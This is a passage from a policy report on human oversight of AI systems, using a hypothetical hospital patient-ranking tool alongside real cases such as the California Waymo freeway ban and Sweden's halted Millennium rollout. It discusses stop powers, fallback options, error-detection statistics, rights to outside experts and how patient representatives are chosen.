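A stop power depends on someone being able to see and describe the danger, which is possible with some AI failures. Suppose an update to the hospital's patient-ranking software gives every patient from one clinic a score of zero. A nurse notices that none of them are on the morning list, and the hospital should go back to its paper list that day. The Swedish procedure would suit this case well, because the representative could stop the system and an inspector would rule by the next evening.

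Now suppose that the software ranks patients with unusual symptoms slightly too low, so that two seriously ill people a month wait too long. No single morning looks dangerous, and detecting the pattern may take months of records. By then the hospital has used the software for so long that it sounds odd to call the danger immediate.

The Australian wording handles this better because its test is whether the exposure is immediate. A patient added to a faulty ranking is exposed immediately, even if the illness gets worse only months later. But under both Australia's model law and Sweden's law, this power protects only workers, so a representative could not use it to stop the software to protect patients. A law on stopping AI systems would have to cover everyone they affect, as Victoria's safety law covers anyone threatened by dangerous work.

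The committee would also have to direct the order at the right party. If the software also books appointments automatically, telling specialists to stop using the list won't stop the bookings. Queensland's written notice to the business is a better model, since the business can switch off automatic booking. Such a notice could protect the local committee's own patients, but not those at other hospitals running the same version. Only the developer or a regulator can act everywhere, so any local stop should trigger an immediate report to both.

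Stopping a machine usually harms nobody, but stopping software that a service relies on can make things worse. If the faulty version overlooks, say, 12 of every 100 seriously ill patients and specialists working from paper would overlook eight, the hospital should stop using the software. If the specialists would overlook 15, because the paper list is slow and nobody has practised with it, patients are safer with the faulty software until the hospital has something better. A committee therefore needs to know how well the fallback works before an emergency. Ontario's limits on refusals by hospital staff reflect a similar concern that stopping work can harm patients.

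### Waymo and the California freeways

A recent ban in California shows how a regulator can act on a visible danger without closing a whole service. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's cars from all California freeways.

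Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department found the cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions. Waymo said the construction-site incident had caused no injuries or collisions. The department was therefore acting on near misses. A committee that waited for injuries before stopping a system would act much later.

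The department could act quickly because Waymo needs its permission to operate. It added a freeway restriction to the company's permit, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The restriction stays until Waymo corrects the problems, so the company has to show that its cars are ready to return. Waymo kept driving on city streets. It also paused freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which the California order did not cover, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. That was sensible if the same fault could appear there.

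The ban may have made some passengers less safe, because some who lost their freeway ride presumably travelled with a human driver instead. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers had. But an average over all those miles is weak evidence of how the cars behave around road crews, and most of the benefit remained because the ban covered only freeways.

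Road workers, who were among the people most at risk, had no comparable power. They could refuse to work beside the traffic, but they couldn't order the cars off the road.

### Three days in Västra Götaland

In November 2024, the Swedish region of Västra Götaland launched a patient record system called Millennium and halted it three days later. Millennium is hospital software from the American company Oracle, not an AI system. But the case is useful because Sweden has one of the world's strongest powers to stop work, and the hospital's safety representatives had expected problems.

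Several risk assessments took place before the summer, but participants struggled to judge the consequences because they saw only parts of the system in short videos, according to VGLF's *Verksamhetsberättelse 2024* (2025), the annual report of the region's doctors' union. The union also considered the staff training inadequate, but the region kept to its timetable. The union's local branch at Södra Älvsborg Hospital asked management months in advance to introduce the system one unit at a time or to test it as a whole first, for example on emergency care. VGLF (2025) reports that these requests achieved nothing.

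The system went live on 12 November. Basic functions failed, and staff in some departments had to use pen and paper, according to heise online's *Scrapping the millennium*. The next day, the doctors' principal safety representative used the slower Swedish procedure to demand early action on working conditions. The union also reported the system to the health-care inspectorate and the medical products agency. The region's auditors, Gabrielsson Fredrikson and Iveroth Persson (2026), recorded in *Regionstyrelsen* that the region halted the launch on 15 November because it could not guarantee patient safety.

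The work inspectors arrived on 17 December, more than a month after the system was taken out of use. They criticised how the hospital managed working conditions and, according to VGLF (2026), ordered it to make sure staff knew how to get support after a crisis. The order may have been worthwhile, but it had little to do with the danger to patients.

The union's account describes the slower request but no formal stop. A stop might have failed, since the law covers danger to workers and the main danger here was to patients. The representatives also collected examples of faults from doctors and passed them to managers, politicians and journalists. Heise attributes the halt to loud protests from staff in general. The representatives plausibly helped to organise this pressure, but nobody can say whether the region would have stopped without them.

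Västra Götalandsregionen says in *Aktuellt*, a page of official notices, that it took many measures to protect patients during the launch. The same page reports that KPMG, the consultants the region had hired to review the launch, clearly criticised both the launch and the events behind it.

The region could return to its old record systems within days because it still had them. It later decided not to resume the project and wrote off 1,326 million kronor. Trust also suffered. The hospital branch reported in 2026 that doctors had become less willing to help with development work, and quoted one view that managers who had ignored them over Millennium would do so again. If a hospital overrides its committee on one AI system, nobody may want to sit on the committee for the next one.

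### Agreement before use

A committee would need to stop AI systems less often if nobody could introduce one without its agreement. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts have something close to this. Their six-year contract, ratified in February 2025, bans fully automated equipment and lets employers introduce partly automated equipment only after the two sides have agreed on staffing and job protection.

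The union only has to withhold its agreement and does not have to prove any danger, immediate or otherwise. The court in Nanterre likewise suspended a company's AI tools because consultation was unfinished, without deciding whether they were safe. A rule like this is much easier to apply to software than a test of imminent harm, since anyone can check whether an agreement exists.

A veto still needs someone to notice a breach and act on it. In June 2024, under the previous contract, the union broke off national talks after discovering that a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was processing trucks through an automated gate without its members. In October the dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. Their veto is powerful because they can stop the trade of half a country. Patients, benefit claimants and most office workers have no similar power, so a court or regulator would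 have to enforce their veto.

The dockworkers' clause mainly protects jobs, and any gain in safety is incidental. It could keep out equipment that would make the docks safer. An AI committee with a veto could similarly reject a better version of the ranking software because it threatened someone's job. A neutral body that settles deadlocks, like the German conciliation boards, would reduce this risk.

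### Less than a full stop

For most AI problems, a committee will get more use out of measures that reduce the harm while the service keeps running.

The simplest option is to go back to the previous version. This works well when an update caused the problem and the older version has a known record. But a developer that runs the software on its own computers may have deleted or withdrawn the old version. The hospital may also have months of data that only the new version can read. A purchase contract should therefore oblige the developer to keep the previous version ready for a fixed period. Rehearsing the switch also helps, because a hospital that has never done it may take days.

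Human review of every case is possible even if there is no earlier version of the software. Specialists read each patient's notes and decide how urgent the case is, with or without the software's score. This is expensive, since 200 patients a day at three minutes each would take ten hours of specialist time. Reviewers may also start to approve whatever the software suggests, especially if managers keep the old targets for speed. The hospital could guard against this by hiding the score until the specialist has made a judgement. Few hospitals could keep up full review for months, so it suits a short period while someone investigates.

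A pause on new users stops the problem from spreading without affecting current users. The developer might stop selling the software to new hospitals, or a hospital might keep it in two departments and cancel the launch in a third. This is a reasonable response to early, uncertain evidence because it disrupts very little. But it does nothing for the patients already on the list, so the pause needs a date by which someone must decide whether to lift it or go further.

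In a staged release, an operator expands a system's use or loosens supervision step by step. Utah is trying this with an AI system from the company Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026 that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm a mistake can do.

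The numbers are small for rare errors. If the system makes a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000, the chance that at least one appears among the first 100 patients is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

and among the first 500 it is about 39 per cent. The pilot would therefore probably reach its lightest stage of supervision before anyone had seen such a mistake. That may be acceptable for acne cream but not for software that decides which seriously ill patients wait. The number of cases at each stage should depend on how severe and how rare the worst errors are. A staged release also needs a rule for going back a stage, otherwise bad results lead only to discussion.

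Region Skåne, in southern Sweden, had bought the same record system and set a series of checkpoints for it to pass before launch. Region Skåne (2026) reported that the system had failed the third because some parts worked but were not efficient enough. It also doubted whether the current generation of Millennium could be made fit for purpose. Stopping a system at a checkpoint is far less disruptive than halting it three days after launch, and nobody has to prove that a disaster is about to happen.

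These measures could be combined with the legal forms used in workplaces. The less disruptive a measure is, the easier it should be to trigger. One committee member could demand human review of a single suspicious case. Two members, one from each side, could order a return to the previous version, much as certified members do in Ontario. For slow harm, the committee could issue something like an Australian improvement notice, which the hospital would have to obey or challenge by a fixed date. If the danger were immediate, any trained representative could stop the system alone, provided the agreed fallback was ready and an outside authority would rule by the next day.

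No country appears to have tried this combination, and a quick decision from the authority would be the hardest part to deliver. A Swedish inspector can look at a scaffold and decide within an hour whether it is safe, but an inspector judging ranking software may need test results, patient records and help from the developer. If the authority can't decide by the next day, it should say which measure applies in the meantime. Human review of every case would often be best, because it protects patients without treating the representative's suspicion as proven.

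## What members can see for themselves and what needs experts

A committee needs two kinds of knowledge to oversee the hospital's ranking software. Nurses, specialists and patients know what happens on the wards and the waiting list each day. Working out how often the software goes wrong, why, and for which patients takes data and some training in statistics. Few members will have both kinds of knowledge, so the committee has to get technical help without handing its decisions to the people who provide it.

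### What people close to the system notice

People who work with a system every day see how their colleagues use it. Suppose some nurses discover that the software moves patients up the list if their notes contain "chest pain", and start adding the phrase for anyone they are worried about. This may protect a few patients, but it pushes others down the list and makes the hospital's data less reliable. Any nurse on the ward could explain this to managers, who see only that scores are rising.

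Staff also see near misses. A specialist who happens to open a low-ranked file and finds a serious illness has caught an error, but the hospital's figures may never show it because the patient got treatment in time.

Research on workplace committees offers some evidence that this knowledge matters. Morse and colleagues found a link between injuries and disagreement over safety, which may arise because workers see hazards that managers miss, although bad relations could also explain it. Boudreau's finding on communication also suggests that workers' knowledge matters.

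Members usually have to use a system before they can judge it, as hospital staff in Västra Götaland discovered with Millennium.

However, it is hard to judge rates from local experience. A nurse may remember three shocking delays from last month without knowing whether three is more than usual. She also won't see the patients who gave up and went elsewhere. Causes are just as hard to judge from the ward, because longer waits could come from the software, from a new clinic that refers more patients, or from a specialist's sick leave. And if the software does worse for a small group of patients, each nurse may meet too few of them to notice.

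### Representatives who gather their own evidence

Safety representatives have long faced the same problem with hazards such as fumes, which can take years to make anyone ill. The Canadian sociologist Alan Hall studies representatives who deal with it by doing their own research, and calls them "knowledge activists". The idea came from interviews with union co-chairs of committees at 31 car and car-parts plants in Ontario (King, Oudyk and Hall, 2017). Some co-chairs concentrated on immediate, visible safety problems, while others paid more attention to health.

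For *Making Participation Work in the New Economy* (2013), Hall, King and colleagues surveyed 888 worker representatives across Ontario and carried out 51 follow-up interviews. About a third of the representatives had less than an hour of paid time a week for the role. Nearly two thirds spent less than an hour a month on their own training, including a fifth who spent none. But 23 per cent spent at least two hours a week searching for information and doing research.

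The representatives who spread their time over more activities, and spent more of it talking to workers and managers, tried to change more things and reported more success overall. They attempted both cheap improvements, such as tidier work areas, and expensive ones, such as new ventilation. Many of the others had never attempted the harder changes. Across the whole sample, about half had never tried to improve ventilation, and 56 per cent had never tried to change anyone's workload. Changes to workload are also one of the main ways an AI system can affect staff.

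*Knowledge Activism and Workplace Mental Health*, a talk by Hall (2024), describes how knowledge activists learn about a hazard from courses, colleagues and outside specialists, and explain it to other workers so that more people watch for it. They then take managers a proposed solution, with its cost, and keep raising it for months if necessary. At the hospital, a nurse might spend a month recording every seriously ill patient she found near the bottom of the list. She could ask a statistician what can be concluded from the record, and then propose a daily manual check that would take a specialist half an hour.

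The survey can't show that this approach caused the successes. Representatives judged their own results, and the researchers found many of them through unions and training courses, so 88 per cent came from unionised workplaces. An employer who gives representatives more time may also be more willing to agree to changes. Time alone accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how many changes representatives attempted (a correlation of 0.32).

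The evidence on training is also mixed. Pennsylvania firms that trained their committees had fewer injuries, but Boudreau found no sign that two days of training explained the gains in Bangladesh. Training probably helps most when members also have paid time to apply it.

Training can also be a condition for using certain powers, as with Australia's five-day course for safety representatives. This reasonably addresses employers' fear of reckless decisions, but it gives a reluctant employer a reason to delay the training. Australia's model law limits this delay by requiring the employer to release the representative for the course within three months of a request and to pay for it. An AI law that ties powers to training would need a similar deadline.

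A committee that relies on one dedicated member is fragile. When Hall's team tried to recontact a group of knowledge activists after a year, several had quit or had effectively lost their jobs. Others described long unpaid hours, threats from managers and isolation. Hall said that nobody appears to have studied representatives' stress directly. In his interviews, representatives with good support from a union or from Ontario's occupational health clinics for workers seemed more confident about continuing. Hall was speaking at the clinics' invitation, but it is plausible that people last longer in a difficult role when they can call someone for advice.

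### How many cases it takes to detect a change

Even a determined member cannot answer some questions alone. Suppose the hospital sees 400 urgent patients a week and the software ranks 2 per cent of them, or eight people, too low. After an update the rate rises to 3 per cent, or twelve people. No one could detect the rise from a single week's figures, because a weekly count that averages eight will sometimes reach twelve by chance.

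To detect the rise reliably, the committee has to compare many cases from before the update with many from after it. A standard approximation for the number needed in each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the old rate of missed cases and p₂ is the new one. The figure 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent if nothing has changed (5 per cent significance). The figure 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change of this size (80 per cent power). For a rise from 2 to 3 per cent, this gives

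n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 3,800

The hospital would therefore need nearly ten weeks of cases from before the update and nearly ten from after it. Even then, it would miss a real rise of this size one time in five.

Twenty hospitals of the same size that used the same version could collect 3,800 cases in about half a week. If each hospital waited the ten weeks for its own figures, the faulty update would lead to about 38 extra missed cases per hospital, or about 760 in total. Pooling their figures would reduce the total to about 38, or about two per hospital.

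These numbers are a best case. The hospitals should collect at least a full week of data, since weekend patients may differ from weekday ones, and doctors need time to find out who was seriously ill. All twenty would also have to define a missed case the same way. Each hospital could send weekly counts of its urgent patients and missed cases without exchanging medical records.

A hospital on its own can save time by starting to count before anyone becomes suspicious. If it already knows the old rate accurately from years of records, it needs only about 1,750 cases after the update, which would take a little over four weeks.

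Pooling is even more useful for small groups. If one urgent patient in ten speaks a minority language, a single hospital sees 40 such patients a week. It would need almost two years of cases in each period to detect the same rise within that group, while twenty hospitals pooling their cases would need about five weeks.

However, pooled figures can hide a local fault. Suppose the rate rises to 3 per cent at one of the twenty hospitals because the update misreads the format of that hospital's test results. The pooled rate would rise only from 2 to 2.05 per cent. Detecting that would take more than 1.2 million cases in each period, or about three years of data from all twenty hospitals. A nurse at the affected hospital could notice within days that patients with abnormal blood tests kept appearing at the bottom of the list. Hospitals that pool their data therefore still need local committees.

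A before-and-after comparison also can't show that the update caused the rise, which might be due to a bad flu season. The developer could test this by giving the update to ten hospitals a month before the other ten. If missed cases rose only in the first ten, flu would be an unlikely explanation.

### Four kinds of technical help

A committee can train its own members, hire an adviser whom the affected side chooses, share technical staff with other committees, or have someone independent test the system. The table compares what each option would give the hospital's committee and what it would cost.

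| Help | What it adds | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Members ask better questions and are harder to mislead with an average | Five days for nine members takes 360 hours, worth about $12,500 at the hourly value implied by Morse and colleagues' figures | Members leave and take the knowledge with them |
| Adviser chosen by the affected side | Someone can read the developer's documents on members' behalf | A daily fee, which the German government put at €833 in 2021 | An outsider may know little about how the hospital works |
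| Shared technical staff | Pooled figures, and continuity when members change | One salary, which would give each of twenty hospitals about eleven days' work a year | Staff at a distance may overlook local faults |
| Independent testing | Evidence before the system affects any patients | Access to both versions, past cases with known outcomes, and doctors' time to check them | Tests don't show how staff will use the results |

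Shared staff look like the best value for a system that many hospitals use, because the most important calculation depends on pooled data. They could also train two or three members of each committee, which costs much less than sending every member on a five-day course.

Independent testing is the best protection against a bad update. The tester runs past cases through the old and new versions and counts how many seriously ill patients each one ranks too low. Both versions handle the same patients, so a flu season or a new clinic cannot explain a difference in the counts. The hospital needs the developer's co-operation for this test, so it should secure access for testers in the purchase contract. A committee in a small clinic that uses an unusual product may have nobody to share staff or tests with and would depend more on a hired adviser.

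### Germany's right to an expert on AI

German works councils could call in an outside expert long before AI became common, but only if they needed one to do their job properly. For questions about software, a council first had to check whether it could get the answer from the company's own specialists or from technical literature. Employers could therefore argue that an expert was unnecessary.

Since 2021, the Works Constitution Act has settled that argument for AI. When a works council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, an expert is "deemed necessary", in the English version of the law provided by the Federal Ministry of Justice. The employer and the council may also agree on a permanent expert. The government wrote in its explanation of the bill, published by Germany's upper house (Bundesrat, 2021), that the two sides would now have to agree only on the choice of expert and the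 fee.

The employer still has considerable influence, because it can object to the council's choice of expert or to the fee, and the dispute may take longer than the software project. The government's estimate of €833 assumed one day of an expert's time, which might be enough for a first reading of the documents but not for a test of the system. Staff councils in public bodies, which include many German hospitals, have no equivalent automatic right.

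*Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) has the best recent evidence on how works councils use the 2021 right. It draws on interviews with 224 councils in 2024 and 233 in 2025, in workplaces with at least 50 employees and mostly in industries where AI is likely to be useful. Only 16 per cent of the councils interviewed in 2024 had used the right, and 17 per cent of those interviewed in 2025. Some had no need for it, since about a quarter of the workplaces in the 2025 survey were neither using nor trialling AI. Others may have found advice elsewhere, as 26 per cent said they had used outside advice to learn about AI.

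Works councils in workplaces that used AI reported better access to some kinds of help, but outside advice became a bigger problem.

| Works councils that said they had enough | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Information from management to understand the AI in use | 25% | 37% |
| Training courses on AI | 42% | 57% |
| Time to become familiar with AI | 34% | 39% |
| Expertise of their own | 32% | 37% |
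| Advice from outside experts | 47% | 33% |

The changes in time and in the councils' own expertise were small enough to be due to chance. The fall in satisfaction with outside advice is surprising because more councils were getting it. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack suggest that general advice may no longer be enough once a company starts using several specific systems. For example, a council can't learn from a lecture on how AI works whether the company's software, with its current settings, treats older applicants fairly.

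The 2021 rule may also have shifted the argument to whether a product counts as AI. The law doesn't define AI, and an employer who accepts that a product counts as AI may have to pay for an expert. The share of councils reporting disputes with management over what counted as AI rose from 22 to 28 per cent. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack think the cost of experts could be one reason. In 2021 the BVAU, an association of company employment lawyers, warned that the rule could make negotiations over technology considerably more expensive, and these disputes lend its warning some support.

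The councils that most need the right may also find it hardest to use. In *Zwei Welten der KI in der Arbeitswelt*, his report on the 2024 survey, Krzywdzinski found that most councils in conflict with management lacked enough expertise and information about AI. These councils also have to agree on an expert with those same managers.

It is too early to say whether the experts improve decisions. The number of surveyed workplaces with a specific agreement on AI rose from four to 31, but many had probably negotiated theirs without using their right to an expert, and an agreement does not prove that employees are better off. The labour ministry has commissioned an evaluation of the 2021 law, and IAW's *Evaluation of the Works Council Modernisation Act (BRModG)* lists it as under way. The right remained in force in July 2026, according to Covington's *Works council rights in AI implementation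 projects* (2026).

### The French council's expert

In France, the social and economic committee can call in an expert when there is a serious and current risk, or when the employer introduces new technology or plans a major project that changes health, safety or working conditions. OPPBTP's *Article L2315-94 du Code du travail* (2022), a guide from the construction industry's safety body, lists these grounds. An accredited organisation must have certified the expert's competence (OPPBTP, *Article R2315-51 du Code du travail*, 2022), which the German clause does not require. For new technology, the employer normally pays 80 per cent of the fee and the committee pays the rest from its own budget, which gives the committee a reason to limit the work to what it needs.

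French councils are used to working with experts. In Syndex's *État du dialogue social en France* (2026), 82 per cent of 1,167 employee representatives surveyed in autumn 2025 said their council sometimes used an expert for its consultations. That figure covers consultations on every subject, including company finances, and nobody seems to have counted the expert reports on AI. Syndex sells this expertise to councils, so it has an interest in showing that they need more of it.

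For AI, the main obstacle is that many employers skip the consultation at which the expert would help. In companies that had AI or were introducing it, 68 per cent of representatives said there had been no prior consultation. This complaint is unlikely to be one-sided, because 65 per cent of managers said the same.

French courts have also differed on when employers must consult. On 29 January 2026, the court in Nanterre recognised a fairly broad right to consultation before a company deploys any new tool that includes AI, according to *Déploiement de l’IA*, a commentary by the law firm CMS. CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important rendant nécessaire la consultation* reports a different outcome in a dispute over an expert on Microsoft's Copilot 365 assistant. The court decided that letting staff use the assistant, with training, did not affect their health or working conditions and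 so was not a major project. It added that consultation during a trial of the assistant would have been premature. The council had not relied on the separate ground of new technology, which CMS thinks AI can certainly meet.

In both countries the right to an expert depends on a legal category, and employers can dispute whether a product fits it. A simpler rule for an AI committee would give the affected side a fixed number of expert days each year to use on any system within the committee's remit. The hospital would know the maximum cost in advance, and the committee would have to save its expert days for the systems that worried it most.

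### Can lay members judge modern AI?

Critics can reasonably object that nurses and patients can't assess a modern AI system. Even developers often can't explain why a large model gave a particular answer. A committee that doesn't understand the technology might block a useful tool because of one frightening story, or approve a dangerous one because the presentation was impressive.

Defenders reply that many of the decisions are not technical. Suppose the developer offers the hospital two settings. The first misses eight urgent patients a week and wrongly marks 300 others as urgent. The second misses twelve but wrongly marks only 100. An engineer or statistician can estimate these figures. But someone must then decide whether sparing four urgent patients a delay justifies 200 more false alarms, which take specialists' time away from everyone else. That is a judgement about whose waiting matters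 most, and technical training gives nobody special authority to make it.

Members can also judge what the software is for and how it affects them. Patients can say whether they accept a new use for the scores, such as cancelling appointments, and specialists know whether they have time to disagree with the list.

This reply is only partly convincing, because the two kinds of question are hard to separate. Whether a purpose is acceptable often depends on how well the software performs, and members can judge errors sensibly only if someone describes them fairly. "The software finds 97 per cent of urgent patients" and "the software misses twelve urgent patients a week" can describe the same results, but the first sounds much more reassuring. Members should see both the percentage and the number of patients.

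Organisers often ask lay people the wrong questions. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, discusses a review of 80 projects that involved the public in AI. The vast majority consulted particular communities on narrow details of implementation and gave them no real power to decide. A hospital that asks patients about the colour of a warning label makes little use of what they know. Asking which mistakes they could live with would be more useful, but the hospital would then have to take the answer seriously.

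### When advisers steer the committee

The developer's staff will often know more about the software than anyone else on the committee, and they can steer the other members without saying anything false. For example, they might count a case as missed only if the patient waited more than four weeks, even though the hospital's doctors consider one week dangerous. The reported rate of missed cases would look low, and members who saw only the final figure would have no reason to question it.

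An independent adviser can also steer the committee. An adviser whom the hospital pays and may hire again has a reason to avoid upsetting managers, and one who earns more when a committee orders another study has a reason to find new problems. French-style certification may keep out incompetent experts, but it can't remove these incentives. One partial remedy is for the affected side to choose the adviser and the hospital to pay a fixed fee, whatever the findings.

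Even an honest expert can dominate the meetings. If every discussion turns to error rates and model versions, a nurse may stop mentioning that patients can't get through on the phone. Hall found that knowledge activists recognized and resisted managers' attempts to confine them to technical and bureaucratic work. They used research to pursue problems they and their colleagues chose. An AI committee could also choose its own problems by hearing from staff and patients first, then writing down its questions before the developer's presentation. The developer's staff should answer those questions and leave before members decide what to recommend.

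Members should also ask the adviser how the figures would change under a different definition of a missed case. If the rate is 0.5 per cent with a four-week limit and 3 per cent with a one-week limit, the committee can see that the choice matters and ask the doctors which limit is safer. The adviser should leave the committee the data, the definitions and the calculation, so that someone else can check the result and repeat the calculation after the next update.

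## Who can speak for patients, claimants and residents

The hospital's AI committee could fill its staff seats much as a factory does, but the patients' seats are harder. A welfare agency would have the same trouble with benefit claimants, and so would a city with the residents whose number plates its police cameras read. Someone has to decide who belongs to each group, who chooses its representative, and who pays for the representative's time.

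### Why a workforce is easier to represent

A factory's payroll lists nearly everyone its safety committee is meant to protect. These workers see each other every day, so they can find out who is willing to stand for election, hold a vote and take complaints to the winner. Many stay in the job long enough for a two-year term to make sense. The law can also protect the members they choose, because courts can recognise the usual reprisals, such as dismissal or lost pay.

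The hospital's software ranks 400 urgent patients a week, or more than 20,000 a year. Few of them meet one another or know that software ranked them. Only the hospital has all their names, and it can't give a list of sick people to a patient who wants to organise the others.

Patients also have conflicting interests, whereas workers mostly share an interest in safety. Everyone who works near a machine benefits from a guard, but a ranking of patients can move one up only by moving another down. A committee member who speaks for cancer patients may press for a change that delays people with heart disease. Residents disagree too. Someone whose car was stolen may welcome the plate readers that a neighbour regards as surveillance.

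The law gives little help with these conflicts. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* (Kaminski and Malgieri, 2025) surveyed American and European laws that invite affected groups to help govern AI and personal data, and found that almost none explained what it means to represent a group. Colorado's law on facial recognition, for example, set up a task force with one seat for a person representing "disproportionately impacted communities". That person would have to speak for many communities that may disagree.

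### Four ways to choose members

| Method | Independence from the operator | Knowledge | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election | High, if the operator does not control who can stand | Varies with the candidates | Predictable |
| Nomination by organisations | High, unless the operator funds the organisation | Often long experience of the problem | Low, since the same people may stay for years |
| Random selection | High | Everyday experience, but little background at first | High, unless terms are long |
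| Appointment by the operator | Low | Often professional expertise | Up to the operator |

Elections give members the clearest claim to speak for others, but an election needs voters who know it is happening. In England, patients and residents have been able since 2004 to join NHS foundation trusts, which run hospitals, and elect governors who appoint and can remove the chair. Most residents never joined, and turnout among those who did was often low. In 2025 the government announced that it would drop the requirement for trusts to have governors. An election about one piece of hospital software would probably attract even fewer voters.

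Letting organisations nominate members avoids this problem because a patients' charity or a tenants' association already has members, staff and some knowledge of the subject. In Amsterdam, a standing council of welfare recipients and advocates was able to object to a fraud-detection system before the city tried it. But people without an organisation get no seat, and patients whom software ranked too low, for example, have no association. Kaminski and Malgieri also warn against relying on the most privileged members of a disadvantaged group, who may have little in common with the rest.

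Random selection reaches people whom no organisation represents. The legal scholar Ngozi Okidegbe, whose work Kaminski and Malgieri discuss, proposes choosing community members much as courts choose juries. On a small committee, though, chance can easily leave a group out. If one patient in ten speaks a minority language, the probability that six randomly chosen patients include none of them is

0.9⁶ ≈ 53%

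Even with twelve patients, the figure is 28 per cent. The hospital can fix this by drawing some names from each group separately, but it can do less about refusals. Often only a few in every hundred people invited to citizens' assemblies agree to take part, and those who accept may be healthier, or angrier, than those who refuse.

Having the operator appoint members is the quickest method and can produce a competent committee. It also lets an operator such as a hospital leave out anyone who has caused it trouble. The Massachusetts interviews gave no sign that the selection method matters, but they covered too few firms to rule out an effect.

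A mixture would suit the hospital best. Patient organisations could nominate two members, and an independent body could draw two more from recent patients. Their three-year terms would overlap so that they don't all leave at once. The nominated members would know how to read a report and whom to call, while the recent patients would be more likely to point out problems such as an appointment letter that makes no sense.

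### Pay, removal, secrecy and reprisals

A nurse attends a committee during paid hours, while a patient may lose a day's wages. Unpaid seats therefore tend to go to people who are retired, well off, or employed by a charity that pays them to attend. *The urban right to AI* (2026) notes that many participatory AI projects also depend on training, translation and sustained payment. Paying patient members would cost little. If four of them each spent six hours a month, their 288 hours a year would cost about $10,000 at the roughly $35 an hour implied by Morse and colleagues' figures. For benefit claimants, the agency would also have to ensure that the payment did not reduce their benefits.

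Who funds a committee affects what its members feel able to say. Kaminski and Malgieri point out that people a company hires temporarily to comment on its system may find it harder to contest it. They prefer public funding, possibly from a tax on technology companies or from fines. A fixed levy on operators, with the proceeds distributed by an outside body, would have much the same effect.

The hospital should not be able to remove a patient member. An organisation can recall the person it nominated, which keeps that person answerable to it, but it may also use recall to punish a member who changes their mind after seeing the evidence. No organisation can recall a randomly chosen member, so the committee needs a rule for removing one for misconduct or repeated absence, and someone outside the hospital should make the decision.

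Secrecy rules can cut committee members off from the people they speak for. A works council member can still talk to colleagues in general terms, but a patient member who may not discuss the committee's work has no way to learn what other patients think. Meetings could be open by default and close only for medical details or genuine trade secrets, with the reason recorded in the minutes.

Reprisals are the hardest problem to deal with. A patient depends on the hospital for treatment and a claimant depends on the agency for rent, and neither has an employment contract that a court could enforce. Fear of a delayed appointment or an extra fraud check may be enough to keep them quiet, even if nobody threatens them. The agency could have a separate office handle committee members' cases. It could also be required to prove, as employers in Ontario are, that any adverse decision about a member was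 not a reprisal. A nominating organisation can also give members some protection by raising complaints without saying whose case prompted them.

### Employer-dominated committees in American law

In the United States, an employer that hand-picks a staff committee may be breaking the law. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 forbids employers to dominate a "labor organization" or give it financial support. The term covers any committee that includes employees and exists at least partly to deal with the employer over matters such as grievances, pay or working conditions. Congress wanted to stop company unions, which many employers had set up to keep real unions out.

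The rule still applies to committees that most people would not call unions. In 1992 the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces the Act, ruled against Electromation, a non-union manufacturer in Indiana. The company had created committees of employees and managers on subjects such as absenteeism and pay, and had decided what each would discuss. A year later the Board ruled against safety committees at a DuPont plant where the company had bypassed the union. In both cases the committees made proposals and management responded to them, which the Board treated as "dealing with" the employer.

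A committee that only brainstorms or passes on information does not count as dealing with the employer. The Board held in Crown Cork & Seal (2001) that a committee with real authority to decide does not either. Advisory committees that make recommendations are the most common design, and they are therefore the riskiest for a non-union employer if management also controls their members and agenda. In 1996 Congress passed a bill to relax the rule, but President Clinton vetoed it.

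The restriction matters for AI because about 94 per cent of private-sector employees in the United States do not belong to a union. If a non-union company picked five employees to negotiate over its monitoring software, a regulator could order the company to disband the group. The company would face less legal risk if staff chose the members and ran their own side of the negotiations. The Act does not cover state and local governments, nor would it cover a committee of managers and patients with no employees on it.

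Critics argue that the rule discourages employers from listening to staff at all. That is a real drawback, but the rule also blocks the arrangement most likely to produce a symbolic committee. An exemption for AI and safety committees whose worker members are elected by secret ballot would keep most of this protection.

### The Prince William Sound council

The best-documented body for people outside a workplace is in Alaska. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. In a law passed the next year, which appears in govinfo's *Title 33—Navigation and Navigable Waters*, Congress noted a common belief that complacency in industry and government had contributed to the spill. Congress saw involving local citizens as one remedy and used the Sullom Voe oil terminal in the Shetland Islands as its model.

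The Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council (PWSRCAC) has 19 member organisations, including towns and Alaska Native, fishing, tourism and environmental groups. According to PWSRCAC's *2025 Recertification Evaluation* (2025), each appoints a director for two years and can withdraw that person at any time. Eleven other bodies, nearly all government agencies, have non-voting seats. The oil companies have no seat, so the council is not strictly a joint committee. Instead, it works with industry through monthly meetings with Alyeska, the company that runs the oil terminal, and through working groups with shippers and regulators.

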